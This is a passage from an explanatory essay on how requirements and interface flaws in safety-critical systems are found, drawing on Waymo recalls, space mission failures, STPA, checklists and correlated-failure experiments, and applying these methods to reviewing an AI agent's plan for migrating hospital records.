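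The term "missing requirement" fits only one of these reasons. Waymo's engineers surely knew that a car should stay out of closed lanes. A car that does not recognise a closure fails to meet that known requirement, which is closer to a coding error, even if no line of code is wrong. If the car recognises the closure but gives more weight to avoiding something else, the flaw may be a missing or wrong rule about which danger comes first. Each rule can be sensible on its own, like the steps at the water tank. The recall notice does not give the number of cars that had each problem.

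Two other Waymo recalls show the same contrast. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross but, on faster roads, sometimes slowed without stopping. Since the cars had detected the danger, the required response itself may have been wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Drivers have to wait in that situation, and someone at Waymo had very likely thought of that rule.

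Engineers train much of a learned driving system's behaviour from examples, and no document lists every arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles that counts as a road closure. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the system has a requirement and assumptions about the world, but much of its specification is missing. Without a full specification, an investigator cannot always tell a coding error from a requirements flaw.

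An unusual closure missing from the training examples is not quite the same as a requirement missing from a specification, because a learned system can handle many cases that no example covered and can also get a familiar case wrong. Repairs are also harder to confirm. Engineers fixed the Mars Polar Lander software by adding one line, and they could work out exactly what it would do. After retraining a learned driver, they have to test it in many situations and estimate how often it still fails. The November incidents are consistent with a repair that helped in some closures and not in others, though Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm this.

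Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. According to Potter, the company says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than cars with human drivers, and that nobody was hurt and nothing collided in the Route 101 closure. These averages cover all of its driverless miles, so they aren't a good measure of the risk at a freeway closure. They also don't show whether many cars are likely to make the same mistake. Human drivers who misread a row of cones mostly do so independently, but Waymo's cars run largely the same software, and seven of them entered closed lanes on one day. Ariane 5's two guidance units were vulnerable in the same way because they also ran the same software.

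## Which further checks find requirements and interface flaws?

Waymo learned from incidents in traffic that its cars had trouble with road closures. Engineers have several methods for finding such gaps before anyone depends on a system. These methods use information that a local check leaves out, such as a standard list of awkward situations or the behaviour of the whole system.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
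|---|---|---|
| Completeness checklist | A draft specification and a list of questions | Situations for which the specification gives no response |
| Hazard analysis | The losses to avoid and a diagram of what controls what | Safety requirements |
| Interface contracts and recorded assumptions | What each part supplies, expects and takes for granted | Mismatches between parts, or between a part and the world |
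| End-to-end test | The real system or an accurate copy, and a realistic scenario | Wrong behaviour in that scenario |
| Monitoring in operation | Live data and a prediction of what should happen | Surprises, including harmless ones |

### Asking what a specification leaves out

*Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) describes 26 formal criteria that Leveson and her colleagues developed for judging whether control software requirements are complete. They treated the software as a set of states with rules for moving between them. In every state, the rules must cover every possible input, including no input. Suppose the handbrake controller has two rules: release the brake if the engine variable is "up", and hold it if the variable is "idling". These rules don't cover the case where the sensor sends nothing or sends a value that means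 neither.

Lutz translated the criteria into plain English. The *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues contains 16 questions in her wording. Three of them, paraphrased, are:

- Does the specification give a response to out-of-range values for every input?
- Does it give the earliest time at which the software will accept each input, and the latest time at which the data still count as valid?
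- Can an input that arrives before startup affect how the software starts?

The second question fits Mars Polar Lander, whose software probably acted on a touchdown signal about a minute old, and Starliner, whose software read its rocket's clock too early. The first seems to fit Ariane 5, but the value that grew too large was calculated inside the guidance unit, so a reviewer who thought only of outside inputs might have missed it. None of the 16 questions covers units of measurement, so using the list would probably not have saved Mars Climate Orbiter.

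Such matches are easy to find after an accident. Lutz also evaluated the checklist in hindsight, using safety-related errors that engineers had already found while integrating and testing spacecraft. Lutz, Helmer and colleagues report in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family* that the checklist addressed the causes of many of these errors. But a reviewer can still give a wrong answer to a question that addresses the cause of an error. For example, a reviewer asked how the lander's software avoided acting on bad data could have pointed to the rule about two consecutive readings.

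Lutz and her colleagues also tried the checklist on requirements that were still in draft, for a family of cockpit displays. They modelled two parts of the display software and applied 28 questions to one and five to the other, from a longer list of 46. The modelling and the questions together raised 34 issues:

- 11 led to updated requirements or descriptions of the product.
- 9 were open questions for the developers, such as whether an icon should reappear after an error clears.
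- 8 already had answers in the design or in the requirements for neighbouring software.
- 6 came from the analysts' own mistakes.

Of the 34 issues, 20 called for a correction or a decision. Nobody knows how many flaws the questions missed, and building the models may have exposed some of the issues without them. Lutz and colleagues also note that the checklist does not directly address the system's environment. In Jackson and Zave's terms, it is weakest on W, so it might not have led anyone to notice that a car's air conditioner speeds up its engine.

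Engineers have used the criteria on radar systems and on the Japanese module of the space station. They told Leveson that the criteria were very useful for finding important flaws but hard to apply as a checklist. The list has since grown to nearly 60 items, many of them about how people interact with computers. To make the criteria easier to apply, Leveson designed a specification language that enforces some of them automatically.

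### Lutz's recommendations

A checklist examines a document, but many of the flaws that Lutz studied began with what people told each other. *Targeting* those causes was the aim of the six recommendations in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*:

1. Concentrate on the interfaces between the software and the rest of the system.
2. Identify safety-critical hazards early, while analysing the requirements.
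3. Write specifications in a formal notation as well as in ordinary language.
4. Encourage informal communication between teams.
5. Tell developers and testers when requirements change.
6. Include requirements for "defensive design", such as checks on incoming data and protection against overflow.

On the fourth point, Lutz wanted projects to divide responsibility "without modularizing communication". A project can make one team responsible for the sensors and still let its engineers talk freely to the programmers. Informal conversation is a good way to discover that two teams disagree, but somebody then has to record the problem and make sure it gets an answer. Leveson found that people on failed missions reported problems by email and voicemail instead of through the formal system.

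The recommendations follow from Lutz's diagnosis of past errors. Her study did not test whether projects that adopt them make fewer dangerous errors.

### Hazard analysis of a train door

Fault trees, like the one that JPL's experts used before Mars Polar Lander arrived, work backwards from an accident. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work forwards, listing the ways each component could fail and what would follow. Both methods can overlook an accident in which every component works. Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover such accidents too. Analysts using STPA treat an accident as a loss of control and look for dangerous commands, whether or not anything has broken.

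*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a train door controller simple enough to show how this works. The controller receives signals about the door, the train's position and any emergency, then orders a motor to open or close the door. The analysis that follows is an illustration.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, here injury and death, and the hazards that could lead to them. The hazards include an open door on a moving train, a door that closes on somebody, and a door that stays shut when people need to escape.

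Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of which part commands which and what information comes back. The controller commands the motor, the motor moves the door, and a sensor reports the door's position. The controller also needs a signal showing whether the train is moving. Suppose this comes from a sensor on one of the wheels.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) distinguish four kinds in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*.

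| Unsafe control action | Train door example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command does not come | The carriage fills with smoke at a platform, but the controller does not open the door |
| A command comes when it is dangerous | The controller opens the door between stations at full speed |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller opens the door just before the train stops |
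| A command ends too soon or lasts too long | The motor keeps pushing after the door has met somebody's arm |

Whether a command is dangerous usually depends on the situation. For the "open door" command, it depends on whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency. These three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, but the table needs only six rows because being at a platform makes no difference when the train is moving.

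| Train | Emergency? | Is opening the door dangerous? | Is keeping it shut dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped at a platform | No | No | No |
| Stopped at a platform | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopped elsewhere | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In two of these situations, the controller has no safe choice. If fire breaks out on a moving train, somebody has to stop the train first, so the door controller needs a connection to the driver or the brakes. If the train has stopped in a tunnel, the better choice may depend on whether another train is coming. A programmer could implement the rule "open the doors in an emergency" perfectly, and the code would still pass a local check.

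Finally, analysts work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the controller might open the door of a moving train because the brakes have locked the wheels on wet rails. No part has failed, but the sensor correctly registers that its wheel is not turning, and the controller treats the train as stopped. At Warsaw, the A320's software received a similarly misleading indication from the wheels when the tyres slid on a film of water. The train scenario leads to a new requirement that the controller must have evidence from something other than the wheels before it treats the train as stopped.

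Abdulkhaleq and colleagues turn such requirements into formulas. A tool called a model checker then tests each formula against every state that a model of the software can reach. If the software can open the door of a moving train, the model checker produces a sequence of events that leads to that state, which engineers can use as a test. The proof applies only to the model. In earlier work, the researchers built the model by hand from the specification and could not ensure that it matched the program. They have since investigated extracting the model from the code.

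Large systems have too many situations to list, since ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024 combinations. The researchers therefore select a smaller set that still contains, for example, every combination of answers for any two facts. This set can miss a danger that needs three conditions at once, as in the water-tank plan.

### How STPA compared with older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: the train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. At the end of each analysis, the group agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

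| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found by all methods | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found by all methods | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA took the longest but produced the most requirements per hour. The students did not find it significantly harder to understand or use than the other methods.

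The researchers call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of all relevant items that a method finds. Here the three figures add up to 100%, so they show each method's share of a combined list. That list leaves out requirements that every group missed, and the experiment cannot show how many there were.

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but they come from only nine group reports, three for each method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner defined the types of requirement partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method, STPA. They had also developed software for using it. Professionals with years of experience using fault trees might have produced different results.

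In an earlier case study, Leveson, who invented STPA, and colleagues applied it to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They identified hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. The evidence so far suggests that STPA helps people write down more safety requirements, but it does not show that STPA prevents accidents.

### Contracts and recorded assumptions

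A control diagram can show that two parts exchange data without showing that both interpret the data the same way. An interface contract defines what the data mean for both parts. For Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file, a full contract would have given the unit, the range of plausible values, the time each value applied to, and the person responsible for keeping all of this correct.

The orbiter's teams had a correct written agreement on units, but it did not help. A contract is more useful if a computer enforces it. If every number in the file had carried its unit, the navigation software could have converted pound-force seconds to newton-seconds or rejected the file. This check would still have failed if a programmer who trusted the inherited code had wrongly labelled its output "newton-seconds". Assume-guarantee reasoning can show that a set of contracts are compatible, but it assumes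 that the labels are correct.

Two parts can also meet their interface contract and still be dangerous because they are connected. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, give the example of a car radio that gets louder as the car speeds up. The radio needs a data link to the engine's computer, and an attacker might use that link to reach the lights or brakes. Checking the volume control or the speed signal would not reveal this risk.

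Engineers also need to write down their assumptions about the world. Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, reviewed several incidents at an aircraft engine manufacturer. In one, the two computers that controlled an engine powered up at different times. During engine start they commanded maximum fuel flow, and a brief fireball appeared at the back of the engine. The pilots commanded a shutdown, but the fuel valve did not close. Atherton found about seven requirements errors in that part of the software, only two of which were new. Most of the errors had gone unnoticed because other factors masked them.

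The company recorded its assumptions in separate documents from its specifications, so an engineer who changed a requirement might not see the assumptions it depended on. Atherton, whose thesis Leveson supervised, recommended Leveson's "intent specifications", which link high-level requirements to the code and to the hazard analysis so that a reader can follow the links in either direction. On Mars Polar Lander, a link to the reason for the 12-metre clause could have shown whoever transferred the requirements that the clause protected the landing. Such links are useful only while somebody keeps them up to date.

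### Rehearsals and surprises

The engine software had already passed extensive checks at the engine company and its supplier, including tests on an engine on the ground. The problem appeared when engineers tested the engine as part of an aircraft, before certification. This is good evidence for testing whole systems, but chance also played a part, because the pilots had operated the engine in a way the designers had not foreseen. The flaw in Mars Polar Lander's software was also discovered by chance, when an engineer pressed a button too early. A rehearsal is therefore more likely to reveal a flaw if future users take part and do not simply follow the designers' script.

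A rehearsal that relies on simulation can miss flaws if the simulated parts are inaccurate. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, quotes a NASA finding that inaccurate tests of individual models had potentially undermined an end-to-end validation. Boeing's simulated stand-in for Starliner's thruster controller was also inaccurate.

Rehearsals can't cover everything, so NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) recommends designing spacecraft to detect software errors in flight and limit their effects, as well as preventing errors before launch. Lutz's checklist includes a check for feedback that compares the actual effects of the software's outputs with the predicted ones. The comparison helps only if somebody acts on it. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though its navigators could see for months that the thruster files were wrong.

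Monitoring can also reveal misunderstandings before they do harm. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, describe a tester who thought a data channel gave the current value of a counter. It actually gave the highest value the counter had ever reached, so the number did not fall when someone reset the counter. The software was right, and there was a good reason for the design. In the rovers' test reports, Lutz and Mikulski found 26 misunderstandings that had led to no change but might recur in operation.

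When a surprise reveals a missing requirement, a project can change the software or tell its operators to avoid the situation. New instructions are cheaper and avoid the risk of altering critical software. But Lutz and Mikulski recommend changing the software where mistakes would have severe consequences, because several of the anomalies occurred when people did not follow existing procedures. On a long mission, the people who remember why a procedure exists may also leave.

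Monitoring comes too late if the first unexpected event destroys the system. Mars Polar Lander had only one chance to land, and it sent no data during its descent.

### Why another checker of the same kind adds little

A project could try to make up for these weaknesses by having more people, or more AI systems, apply the same method. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment is the classic evidence that this helps less than expected. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs.

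Most of the programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as if the failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. In a later analysis, Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson concluded that using different programming languages would have made little difference.

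The same reasoning applies to checkers. Let θ be the chance that one checker misses a particular flaw. If n equally good checkers work separately, the chance that they all miss it is θⁿ. The share of all flaws that survives is the average of θⁿ, which is at least (average θ)ⁿ. With more than one checker, the two are equal only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

Suppose each checker misses 20% of flaws. If all flaws were equally hard to find, three checkers would together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that 10% of the flaws depend on a fact missing from the documents, so every checker misses them, and that each checker misses one in nine of the rest. Each checker still misses 20% overall, but three together miss 10.1%, and a hundred would still miss 10%. In the water tank example, adding one fire officer would therefore help more than adding a hundred readers of the plan.

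Checks do better when they use different information, because one may catch what another misses. Graydon and Holloway describe the certification of safety-critical software as a series of such filters, but caution that there is little compelling evidence of how well the whole series works. Careful developers might have achieved aviation's good safety record without the standards. Some of the filters also overlap. DO-178C, a widely used standard for aircraft software, includes many checks on whether software meets its requirements but leaves safety analysis outside its scope.

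### Applying the methods to an AI plan

Suppose an AI agent plans to move a hospital's appointment records to a new server. One step copies the records, the next confirms that the copy is complete, and the last deletes the old records to free up space. A local check of the last step would confirm that it deletes the right files and frees the space.

A reviewer using the checklist's question about the age of data would ask whether the copy is still complete when the deletion runs, since clerks may have booked more appointments in the meantime. An analyst using STPA would add the hospital's staff to the control structure and ask who can stop the agent, and whether they would see a problem in time. A contract between the two servers would state which time zone the appointments use. In a rehearsal, clerks could book, change and cancel appointments on the new server. After the move, the hospital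 could compare the number of patients arriving with the number expected, but it would have to keep the old records for a few weeks to correct any mistakes.

In their cockpit study, Lutz and colleagues paired each "what if" with a "handled by", a format that would suit such a review. For example, if data arrive faster than the software can process them, the software ignores the excess. An expert on the displays could then quickly confirm or correct each answer. An AI planner could write similar pairs for every step, and the hospital's staff could correct them without reading the whole plan.

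These checks take time. In the Stuttgart experiment, seven students each spent almost two hours analysing one small system with STPA, about 13 hours of work in total. Checking a plan with 100 steps for four kinds of unsafe action means answering 400 questions, even before considering how the steps combine. Some of the effort is unproductive, since 14 of the 34 issues in the cockpit study required no change to the requirements. Dr. Dobb's concluded from NASA's accident reports that, past a certain point, "humans simply cannot and will not do more checking".

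AI systems could cheaply answer many of the routine questions. But if one model writes the plan, asks the questions and answers them, its mistakes in those tasks are likely to coincide, as mistakes in the 27 programs did. Reviewers could therefore reserve people's time for steps that nobody can undo, such as the deletion, and for steps that affect systems outside the project.

### "Have you thought of everything?"

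In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks whether a hazard analysis is complete and, if so, how you know. He points out that common methods such as FMEA cannot answer this completeness question, and he devised his own method to address it directly.

STPA also depends on the losses that analysts list and the diagram they draw, although its four kinds of unsafe action help them examine each command thoroughly. Suppose the ambulance service reads the hospital's old records every night and nobody on the project knows. The service will not be in the diagram, so the analysts will not ask how deleting the records affects it. A rehearsal with the clerks would not include it either. Monitoring might reveal the problem, but only after an ambulance crew had gone without the information.

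A good list can even make an omission harder to notice. Leveson describes experiments in which people given an incomplete picture of a problem did worse than people given none, because they treated the picture as complete. In one experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff used fault-tree diagrams with parts missing. Experts failed to use the missing information just as novices did, although they could be expected to know it. Reviewers of a plan can guard against this by listing the hazards they can think of before they see the plan or the checklist.
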